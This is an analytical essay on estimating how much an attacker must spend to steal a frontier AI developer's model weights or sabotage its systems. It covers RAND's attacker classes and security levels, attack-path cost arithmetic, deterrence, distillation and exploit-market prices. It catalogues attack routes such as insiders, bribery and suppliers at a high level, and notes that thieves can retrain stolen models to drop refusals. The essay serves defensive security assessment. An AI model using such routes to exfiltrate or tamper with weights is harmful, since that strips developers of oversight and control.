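# Measuring how expensive it is to compromise a frontier AI developer

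## What an AI developer protects and how its attackers are ranked

The cost to compromise a frontier AI developer, a proposed measure of its security, is the least an attacker would have to spend to steal one of its AI models or take over the computers that hold it. A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time. These companies name the kinds of attacker their security should stop, but outsiders can do little to check such statements. A sum of money would be easier to test and compare, if anyone could determine it. The evidence offered for such a figure comes from the prices of hacking tools, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, and the costs of attacks companies commission against themselves.

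Much of this subject's vocabulary comes from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. RAND ranked attackers by the size of the operation they can mount, and ranked defences by which attackers they can probably stop.

### What there is to steal or sabotage

An AI model has an architecture (its structure before training) and model weights (the numbers it learns in training). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A developer also holds algorithmic insights (techniques and know-how for building better models), source code, training data, and the systems that train and run its models. An attacker may want to copy or tamper with any of these. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the subject, says in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that protecting a model from malicious changes is "a whole additional world" on top of protecting it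 from theft.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and five co-authors published in 2024, deals only with the theft of weights, partly because they are so valuable. Weights are the product of all the expensive work in AI development, and a thief gets them without paying for any of it. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using stolen weights is cheap by comparison, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) by RAND's 2024 estimate. The developer also loses all control over how the stolen model is used, because it can't monitor what users ask for and the thief can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

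The other reason is that weights are easier to guard than most of what a developer owns. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out, and most staff who use a model never need to read its weights. By contrast, an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it. The size of the weights doesn't help against sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out.

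When he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in August 2024, Nevo could point to only two leaks of capable models, Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither company had guarded its model closely, and Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked. We can therefore learn very little from these leaks about how well a developer that tries hard to protect its weights would hold up against a determined thief.

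### RAND's catalogue of attacks

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw. An insider is someone, usually an employee, with legitimate access to the developer's systems. A red team is a group that an organisation hires to test its defences by attacking it.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and searched the public record of past break-ins. From this they compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it altogether. The other five are attacks specific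 to AI, unusual kinds of access to data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Most of the 38 vectors have succeeded in at least one real attack. An attacker normally combines several of them into an attack path, the complete sequence of steps from outside the organisation to the asset.

The researchers then scored how feasible each vector is for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 to 5. Each score covers a 20-point band, from a chance of success of up to 20 per cent for a 1 to more than 80 per cent for a 5. Finding and exploiting a single zero-day, for example, scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for criminal syndicates and 5 for states. Bribery scores 1 for a lone professional hacker and 4 for a syndicate. Nine vectors in the table, including armed break-in, score 1 for every attacker below the level of a state and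 higher for at least some states, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text.

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the most basic protection, plus whatever particular defence the vector is aimed at, if any. An attempt counts as a success if it helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. Each score also combines three things that a cost estimate should separate: whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can use it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the expense and the risk. For these reasons, a score of 5 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a frontier developer.

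The scores are also judgements, which RAND collected by expert elicitation, a method of asking specialists for estimates where hard data are missing. Experts gave initial scores, commented on RAND's tentative averages, and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an arithmetic mean. The researchers set aside any opinion that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. Experts agreed fairly well about the three weaker classes and much less well about states. RAND (2024) suspects that its figures are too low, because many of the government specialists said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

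### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND calls the five classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They classify operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency can run an OC4 operation on one target and an OC5 operation on another. RAND matched each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5, defined by the operations that a system at that level can probably thwart.

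| Class of operation | People and duration | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
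| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but far less money and skill | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
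| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND treats the classes as thresholds on a continuum, and the widest gap, between OC4 and OC5, matters most for a frontier developer. A system at SL4 should probably stop a state that spends $10 million, but the scheme leaves open how it would do against one that spends $50 million.

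RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. Nevo described them to Rodriguez and Harris as the "quantity-over-quality" version of what such a state does.

Each budget covers only what the attacker spends on the operation itself. Employing a hundred specialists for a year on $10 million works out to $100,000 each, with nothing left for equipment or exploits, so an OC4 attacker must rely heavily on what it already owns. The resources in the table's column on what the attacker starts with are therefore part of the cost of an attack, though nobody has estimated how much they add.

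Insiders fit the money scale worst. RAND put them in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, not because they spend a million dollars. A researcher with permission to read the weights may need to spend next to nothing. Nevo calculated how quickly this risk adds up. In the example, 50 employees can copy the weights, and the head of the company is 98 per cent sure of each one. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so there is a nearly two in three chance that at least one is not.

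### How algorithmic insights differ

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scheme from model weights to algorithmic insights. They kept the five operational capacities, including their budgets, and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Such insights matter because better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But an insight may take only a few sentences to explain, and it sits in documents, on screens and in people's memories, so it can leak in a conversation at a party. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence (spying through people), and judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs because these exploit the defender's carelessness.

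The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A developer can also aim for different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. By the table's figures, that company expects to withstand a $10 million operation against its weights and a $10,000 one against its insights, so a single figure for the cost of compromising the company would be misleading.

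### A budget in the definition, a list of measures in the benchmark

Each level in RAND's scheme thus already includes a cost of attack. A developer's claim to have reached SL3 implies that an outside team of ten professionals with a million dollars and several months would probably fail. In practice, though, developers work through a benchmark, a list of the measures RAND considers the minimum for that level. SL2 includes keeping weights off laptops and running a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers. SL5 requires eight, and the weights must stay on a completely isolated network except in production use. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

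The researchers built the lists from the feasibility scores. If a vector scores above 1 for some class of attacker, the measures against it belong in the benchmark for the lowest such class. The researchers then adjusted the lists over several rounds of expert comment. The link between a list and the budget of the attackers it should stop is therefore a matter of informed opinion, and the experts disagreed widely about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

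RAND does not offer the benchmarks as a standard, and it calls judging real systems against the levels "a challenging and even controversial task". A developer might reach a level's goal by other means, or might meet every benchmark and still leave a less secure copy of the weights somewhere. Others have since built on the scheme, for instance in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that adopts RAND's goals but explicitly does not adopt its lists of benchmarks.

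So it matters whether anyone can test a system against an attack with the budget specified for its security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, puts the security of frontier AI companies at broadly SL3. If that is right, a syndicate with a million dollars should usually fail against them, while a state with ten million may well succeed. An inspector could usefully check whether a company has the measures on the SL3 list, but that would not show whether they would stop the syndicate. RAND's overview of SL3 calls for an elite external red team with "substantial funding", which would test a company's defenses more directly, but RAND does not specify the amount. RAND also has doubts about cost estimates for attacks by states, because a state can reuse what it has already paid to develop.

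Even a tester who had the money would find the definitions too loose to apply. They describe a system that can "likely" thwart "most" operations, but give no figure for either word.

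## What "the cost to compromise" means

A dollar figure can be as vague as RAND's definitions, even though it sounds more exact. "Stealing this model would cost $5 million" might mean that $5 million buys an even chance or a near certainty, within a month or within ten years, for a criminal gang or for an intelligence agency. Nobody can test the claim until the person making it specifies these details. The cost to compromise is therefore the least that a given type of attacker must spend to reach a given asset, with a given chance of success, within a given time. Anyone who gives a figure should also say whether an attack that the developer detects counts as a failure.

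### Why the definition needs so many parts

Different defences protect a developer's weights, its algorithmic insights and the control of its training systems, so each has its own cost to compromise. The cost also depends on the attacker, because an outsider has to buy or build capabilities that an insider doesn't need. Schneier (1999) argued in *Attack Trees* that the word "security" has no meaning until one knows the answers to questions like "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

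The cost of an attack also depends on whether you count what the attacker already owns. The total cost includes building the capability to carry out the attack. The marginal cost is the extra cost of one more attack once that capability exists. Suppose an intelligence agency has spent $20 million on a team and its tools, and can then attack a company for $500,000. The total cost of its first attack is $20.5 million, while the marginal cost of the next is $500,000, about a fortieth as much. Both figures are correct, but readers can't use either without knowing which cost it measures.

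The definition needs a stated chance of success because otherwise the minimum cost would be close to zero for almost any system, since an amateur might guess a password on the first try. That chance should be below 100%, because there may be no sum that guarantees success. The definition also needs a time limit because an attacker with more time can spend less. An attacker with five years can wait for a careless supplier or a disgruntled employee, while one who needs the model this month has to pay for whatever works now.

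A definition of compromise has to settle whether an attack that is detected can still count as a success. A thief who is stopped by an alarm before copying the model weights has clearly failed, but the case is less clear if the alarm sounds a week later. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses protections that only record a breach reliably, and compares them to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet: a thief can get at the papers but can't hide the damage. That may be enough to protect a tactical plan, since an army that knows its plan has leaked can draw up another. It isn't enough for model weights, because the thief's copy goes on working. After sabotage, however, a developer that discovers the tampering can go back to a clean copy. It is therefore reasonable to count a theft discovered late as a success for the attacker, and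 sabotage discovered before it does harm as a failure.

For a given asset, attacker, time limit and rule about detection, the cost to compromise at probability *p* is the cost of the cheapest plan that gives the attacker at least a probability *p* of success. A tester who finds one plan that meets this threshold has found an upper bound, since the true cost can be no higher than that plan's. Most of the difficulty is establishing a lower bound, which requires knowing that every plan costing less than the bound falls short of *p*, including plans nobody has thought of.

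### From work factor to effort

The idea of rating a defence by the cost of beating it is older than computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder took it from analysts of physical security, who called the cost of getting round a mechanism its "work factor". A designer compares the work factor with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types one every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, so the password may be adequate against that attacker. It is useless against a computer that tests a million a second, which needs less than half a second.

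Even so, Saltzer and Schroeder listed the work factor among principles that apply "only imperfectly" to computers. One can count the guesses it takes to exhaust a set of passwords, but many other protections can't be defeated by systematic attack. An attacker can only wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take. Most of the protections that keep outsiders from a frontier model's weights are of this second kind.

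*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring how well a system resists attack by the mean effort an attacker needs to breach it. The measure is adapted from mean time to failure, which reliability engineers use to describe how long a machine or program is likely to run before it fails. The paper replaced time with effort because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Existing security ratings, such as the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book" levels, ranked systems by the safeguards built into them. A higher rating did not imply that a system would resist attack better, and RAND's lists of measures have the same limitation today.

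Effort in this sense takes in money, elapsed time, skill, and anything the attacker learns by practising on another system. It also covers cases in which time makes no sense as a measure. A bribe takes an instant to offer, and its chance of success depends on its size. If *E* is the effort that the next breach will take, the system's "security function" is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system is still intact after the attacker has spent *e*. The cost to compromise is a point on this curve, with effort expressed in money and the attacker following the best available plan. For an 80 per cent chance of success, it is the smallest *e* at which R(e) has fallen to 0.2.

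The curve may never fall that far. Littlewood and colleagues thought it plausible, at least from an attacker's point of view, that R(e) levels off above zero, so that even unlimited spending leaves some chance of no breach. If it levels off at 0.3, no amount of spending can give an attacker an 80 per cent chance of a breach, though a 60 per cent chance still has a finite cost. Littlewood and colleagues also pointed out that the owner and the attacker see different curves, because the owner doesn't know which attacks are coming and the attacker doesn't know which would work.

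In 1993 Littlewood and colleagues thought they were far from a theory that could measure the security of a particular system. They suggested experiments in which "tame" attackers would try to break into one, and advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because only these are breached often enough to study. A frontier AI developer that hopes to hold off a state needs far stronger security.

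### Costs add along a path, and the cheapest path decides

Attackers usually need several steps and have a choice of routes. Schneier drew this as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. The costs of steps that must all be completed add up, while among alternatives only the cheapest counts. In one of his examples, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs.

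In an invented example, three attack paths lead to an AI developer's weights: one through flaws in its software, one through an insider, and one through a supplier.

| Path | Cost per try | Chance per try | Expected cost per success | Tries for at least an 80% chance | Money needed for those tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $1.0 million | 50% | $2.0 million | 3 | $3.0 million |
| Insider | $300,000 | 25% | $1.2 million | 6 | $1.8 million |
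| Supplier | $250,000 | 40% | $625,000 | 4 | $1.0 million |

The expected cost per success is the cost of each try divided by its chance of success. If each try costs $250,000 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, an attacker needs 2.5 tries on average, so the expected cost per success is $625,000.

Suppose the price of exploits doubles, and that exploits make up the whole cost of the software path and no part of the other two. The software path then rises from $2.0 million to $4.0 million per success. The cost of stealing the weights doesn't change, because a sensible attacker would already have chosen the cheaper supplier path. Closing the supplier path completely would raise that cost, but only to the insider path's $1.2 million.

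An average does not quite fit the definition, though. An attacker who wants at least an 80 per cent chance of success must have $1.0 million available, enough for four tries through the supplier. Three tries give 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, and four give 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. No mixture of the three paths reaches 80 per cent for less. The average outlay is only about $544,000, because the attacker stops at the first success.

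The cost depends heavily on the stated chance of success. One try at $250,000 is enough for a 40 per cent chance, while a 95 per cent chance takes six tries and $1.5 million. A developer could truthfully publish either figure for the same defences, and would no doubt be tempted to choose the larger.

### Whether each try is a fresh start

The arithmetic so far assumes that each attempt is independent and that an attacker who fails can pay to try again. Real attacks are unlikely to work this way.

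A 40 per cent chance of success at the supplier can mean two different things. The supplier might make mistakes at random, so that each try has a 40 per cent chance of finding one. Or there might be a 40 per cent probability that the supplier has a particular weakness. In that case, if the first try fails, the next three will too, so four tries are no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who still wants an 80 per cent chance has to switch to the insider path after the first failure. If tries on that path are independent, one try at the supplier and up to four at insiders give an 81 per cent chance, and the money needed rises from $1.0 million to $1.45 million. Expert estimates, including RAND's feasibility scores, tend to mix the two meanings.

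Littlewood and colleagues identified two opposing effects on an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. Attackers start with their most promising ideas, which lowers the chance for later attempts, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. These effects might roughly cancel out, making the simple arithmetic a fair approximation, but Littlewood and colleagues left that question to experiments.

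A failed attempt may also get the attacker part of the way. Suppose the supplier path has two steps: getting into the supplier, which costs $150,000 and has an 80 per cent chance of success, and getting from there to the weights, which costs $100,000 and has a 50 per cent chance. The costs add to $250,000 and the chances multiply to 40 per cent, as in the table. But an attacker who fails at the second step may still be inside the supplier and need to repeat only that step. The expected cost per success is then $150,000 ÷ 0.8 plus $100,000 ÷ 0.5, or $387,500, instead of $625,000.

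Detection limits what an attacker can gain by trying again. If each whole try again has a 40 per cent chance of success, and after each failure there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer notices and closes the path, the attacker's chance of ever getting in through the supplier is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or about 69 per cent, however much money is available. An attacker who wants an 80 per cent chance can't get it from this path alone. In this example, a moderate chance of detection protects the developer more than doubling the attacker's prices would. Banerjee's short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that thieves might get only "one chance" at a frontier developer because the companies would tighten their security afterwards. But Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if they got many, because security is hard.

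### Sums that are easy to mistake for the cost

What a defender spends is a poor guide to what an attacker must spend. The developer in the example could spend $50 million securing its own software, and a thief could still get in through the supplier for the same price as before.

The cost to compromise a developer is also separate from the damage an attack does. Littlewood and colleagues noted that the attacker's reward does not generally equal the owner's loss, and that a victim of information theft usually still has the information. A gang might sell a stolen model for $5 million to someone who uses it to do billions of dollars' worth of harm, most of it to people who have never dealt with the developer.

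RAND's classes describe the attacker's budget, but whether a budget is enough depends on the target. The value of a compromise to the attacker may be far more or far less than its cost. The usual reason for measuring the cost is to compare it with this value.

### The deterrence argument

The argument is that an attacker will stay away if the attack costs more than it is expected to bring in. Schechter and Smith (2003) applied this argument to computer theft in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, building on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. By this reasoning, an organisation should measure the "cost to break" of its systems and compare it with what thieves stand to gain. Schechter proposed measuring that cost by offering rewards for flaws.

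Let the loot be worth *L* and the chance of success be *p*. A try costs *c*, and with probability *q* it ends in a punishment that the thief regards as equivalent to losing *F*. The try is worth making if

pL > c + qF.

In the invented example, an attempt through the supplier costs $250,000 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If there is no risk of punishment, the attempt is profitable on average when the weights are worth more than $625,000 to the thief. A 10 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $2 million raises that threshold to $1,125,000.

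This conclusion assumes that the attacker wants to profit and won't attack at an expected loss. Schechter and Smith assume this about thieves, but explicitly not about all attackers. A competitor benefits from the victim's losses even without taking anything, and terrorists want to cause damage and are likely to think they have little to lose if caught.

Deterrence also requires attackers to have a fairly accurate idea of their odds, because it depends on what they believe. A gang that overrates itself will attack a system it has little hope of breaking. Excellent defences that nobody knows about won't deter attackers, although they may well stop those who try. Publishing a credible cost figure could help deter attacks if the figure is high, but a low figure would encourage them.

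A further premise is that one victim's assets are all the attacker has to gain, and this is the one that interested Schechter and Smith most. Many organisations run the same software, so a thief who finds a flaw in it can rob them one after another until someone notices how it is done. If each use of the exploit has a probability *d* of revealing the flaw to defenders, who then fix it, the exploit is good for 1/*d* thefts on average. Its value to the thief is

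(pL − qF) ÷ d.

With a 50 per cent chance of success, loot of $1 million per victim, no punishment, and a 25 per cent chance of discovery at each use, the exploit is worth $2 million to the thief, four times what he expects from any single victim. A company may therefore be worth attacking even if a new exploit would cost more than the company itself has to lose. Potential victims can raise the chance of discovery by sharing what they know of past attacks, and doubling that chance halves the exploit's value.

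AI developers are exposed to this sort of reuse because, as Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, they often use some of the same software. But Schechter and Smith think the simple comparison of cost and loot does hold for insiders, who typically commit one crime against one target.

Finally, the defender has to know roughly how much the target is worth to the attacker. A list of credit card numbers at least has a market price, but there is very little evidence for estimating the value of model weights.

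### What stolen weights are worth

Banerjee guesses that a state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model's weights, but gives reasons to doubt it. A thief who tried to sell access to the model would struggle to compete with its developer, which has more computing power and lower costs. The thief would also learn little from the weights alone about how to build the next model, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents. Finally, other models that are nearly as good may be free.

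A rational thief will generally not pay more for a theft than for the cheapest other way of getting something equally useful. The thief could train a comparable model or, much more cheaply, wait for a company to release one with open weights, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag on 3 December 2026 at 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. By these figures, a thief who steals the weights of the best publicly available model gets about three months ahead of someone who downloads the best open-weight one.

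Those who don't want to wait can try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only a customer's access to the other model. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, and that it had significantly shortened their development times and cut their spending on training.

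*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US think tank SCSP, cites at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude models that Anthropic attributes to four of the six. Anthropic attributes more than 28 million of these, made in about six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba. These accusations come from the injured party, and nobody has independently verified the counts.

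It is unclear how well distillation substitutes for stealing a model's weights. The three agencies say that Moonshot AI, another of the six, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. SCSP gives the two models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index as 163 and 158, a gap of 5 points, compared with the average of 8 that Epoch AI found between closed and open-weight models. But SCSP also warns that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese developers' own engineering. In 2025, Brundage thought that people sometimes overstated what distillation could do, and expected that in some cases an attacker would still want the actual weights.

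Distillation is cheap. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of a model's output would cost $500,000, though the company distilling it would also have to pay to train its own model on them. Whether this counts as compromising the developer depends on which asset is being protected. Distillation is an alternative to attacking the developer if the asset is the weights, but it is an attack path, and quite possibly the cheapest one, if the asset is the model's capabilities. In that case, more security around the weights will not raise the cost to compromise.

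These substitutes make the deterrence argument more plausible for models that are already on sale. Such models are less valuable to steal, so a lower cost is enough to make theft unattractive. The substitutes don't reduce the value of stealing an unreleased model, because outsiders can't query it and nobody offers a free equivalent. Banerjee thinks theft makes most sense in this case, especially if the model speeds up AI research. A country that stole a model that made its researchers five times as productive could overtake a rival. A developer that wants to deter theft by cost should therefore base its calculation on its best internal model, whose value outsiders are least able to judge.

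Brundage proposes a different comparison, which doesn't depend on what the weights will earn. Developers should aim to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. He thinks nuclear weapons meet this standard, because states have guarded them so well that anyone who wants one is better off building it. As training AI models becomes more expensive, stealing them must become more expensive too. The comparison must also account for distillation, because a rival that can recreate most of a model's abilities from its outputs avoids the original training cost.

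### Attackers who do not reckon in profit

Brundage mentions that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and it made no money for whoever funded it. When a government wants to slow an enemy's nuclear programme or avoid losing a race for advanced AI, the gain has no market price, so a developer can't show that its defences cost more to beat than the gain is worth. The budget of an OC5 operation can be several times the cost of training a frontier model.

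States do have other reasons to hold back. Banerjee notes that a country would suffer diplomatically if the world learned it had stolen a frontier model from the United States, which is one reason a state thief would probably keep the model to itself. In the formula, this harm is part of *F*, the punishment. A dollar figure for the attack leaves out little of it if the victim can't find out who stole the model, but otherwise the political harm may outweigh everything the state spends on the operation, and nobody outside that government knows how large it would be.

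A high cost still constrains a state, because even a rich intelligence agency has a limited number of skilled people and can't use them on two operations at once. If stealing a model takes a hundred specialists for a year, the agency has to give up whatever else they would have done. It is therefore useful to compare the cost of the attack with the agency's budget and its other targets. A developer can then judge whether a state could afford the attack and what it would have to give up, but whether the state will go ahead depends on how badly it wants the model.

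## What exploit-market prices measure

An attacker who needs an exploit can buy one, and the price becomes part of the cost of the attack. Some of these prices are public. According to the survey of price lists in Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege*, in April 2026 the exploit broker Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, was offering up to $7 million for a full chain that takes over an iPhone and $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco network device. Whether such prices measure the security of a product, or of a company that uses it, depends on what the buyer gets for the money.

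### How the market works

In a typical sale, as ForkLog's *The zero-day market* describes, a researcher finds a flaw and writes an exploit for it, a broker buys the exploit and often makes it easier to use, and a government's intelligence, military or police agency buys the result. Nobody tells the maker of the software, because a fix would soon make the exploit useless. Buyers pay most for exclusive rights because every extra holder gives victims another chance to catch the exploit in use, which could lead to a fix.

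Some middlemen take a commission instead of buying the exploit themselves. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) reports the terms that Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, disclosed in 2019. Shwartz charged companies 17 per cent and governments 15 per cent. Sellers got no advance. The buyer had about two weeks to check that the exploit worked, then paid part of the price and the rest over three to six months.

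Spreading the payments protects the buyer, because the maker may fix the flaw at any time. It also makes the headline price the most a seller can get. One contract, later made public in court, provided for $300,000 at the start and two further payments of $100,000. If the exploit had a 20 per cent chance of failing before each later payment, and failure cancelled whatever was still owed, the contract would be worth $444,000 on average ($300,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 + 0.64 × $100,000), rather than the headline $500,000.

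The buyer also has to pay for repairs after the purchase, because any update to the target product can break an exploit. Ellis imagines a $7 million exploit chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, so three years of maintenance would cost more than the chain itself.

### A flaw, an exploit, a full chain and access

Ellis argues that most disputes about exploit prices come from confusing four different goods. A bare flaw is often useless to an attacker, and its main buyers are bug bounty programmes, which buy flaws to get them fixed. An exploit is more useful, but it usually gets through only one of the several layers of protection on a modern phone or browser. Brokers buy such exploits as parts for a full chain, which joins enough of them to take over the device. The famous prices in the millions are for full chains.

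The fourth good is access, meaning the messages, files or control that the customer ultimately wants. It can cost far less than an exploit chain. Ellis reports that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose internal documents leaked in 2024, charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into, and about $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry.

Access is cheap partly because a seller can use the same tools on many targets. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, includes a leaked 2016 price list from the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. A government paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for its first ten iPhones or Android phones, which comes to $115,000 a phone. A further hundred targets cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. That year, the broker Zerodium offered researchers $1.5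 million for a single iPhone exploit chain.

Of the four prices, the price of access comes closest to the cost to compromise, but sellers publish it the least.

### Confirmed sales

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* ranks its evidence in eight tiers, with court records, leaked invoices and government statements at the top, and broker price lists, forum listings and industry estimates at the bottom. This ranking is sensible because only the upper tiers show that someone paid. AI research agents compiled the paper, and it misdates at least one court sentence, so its figures need checking against the original sources.

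The best leaked evidence comes from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails became public in 2015. It paid between $39,000 and $45,000 each, in instalments, for three non-exclusive Adobe Flash exploits. It also bargained sellers down from $150,000 to $95,000 for an exclusive Windows exploit and from $100,000 to $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit. At the higher end, the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for a way into the locked iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California.

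The most recent court evidence concerns Peter Williams, an Australian who became general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of a US defence contractor. Trenchant makes exploits for the American government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

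*Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, published on the journalist Kim Zetter's site Zero Day, sets out the unusually detailed terms in the court records. Williams agreed to sell the first exploit for about $240,000. A December 2023 contract promised $2 million for another, and the $500,000 contract with its three payments dates from June 2025. In one case he also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Altogether, the contracts promised him more than $4 million, and he received more than $1.3 million upfront.

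Both Ellis and the compilation divide $1.3 million by eight to get about $162,000 per exploit, and compare this with the $20 million that Operation Zero was advertising for a phone chain in 2023. The compilation overstates the gap's importance by calling it the most important data point in modern pricing analysis. The $1.3 million covers only upfront payments, and the contracts promised an average of more than $500,000 each. The records also don't name the products, so nobody outside the case knows whether any of the eight was a complete phone chain. The $2 million contract shows little or no gap, since the court document describes its price as consistent with a bounty that the broker had publicly advertised three months earlier.

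The case shows how far an exploit's price can fall below its value to its maker. Williams told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million, and prosecutors sought that sum in restitution. Zero Day later reported that the court set restitution at $10 million. Even that is more than twice what the contracts promised. A thief has no development costs to recover, so the buyer may have paid less than the tools cost to create.

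### Price lists and forum listings

Zerodium published the first full price chart for zero-days in 2015. Its *Exploit Acquisition Program* offered between $2,500 and $2.5 million per submission. In 2024, Crowdfense had a total budget of $30 million and offered up to $9 million for an exploit chain that takes over a phone through a text message without any action by the owner, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

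A list of this kind advertises the most a broker says it will pay, under conditions the broker sets. The compilation cites Dellago and colleagues (2022) for the rule that brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum. If that still holds, an iPhone chain listed at $5 million to $7 million would sell for between $1.5 million and $4.9 million.

Some offers may not be serious. When Operation Zero announced its $20 million bounty, CPO Magazine wrote that the simplest explanation was that the broker never intended to pay anything close to it. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, said rival brokers were probably paying more than their outdated public lists suggested. He may have been right, since Crowdfense raised its public maximum from $3 million to $9 million the following year. But by August 2025 Operation Zero's own figure had fallen to $2.5 million,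 according to the compilation.

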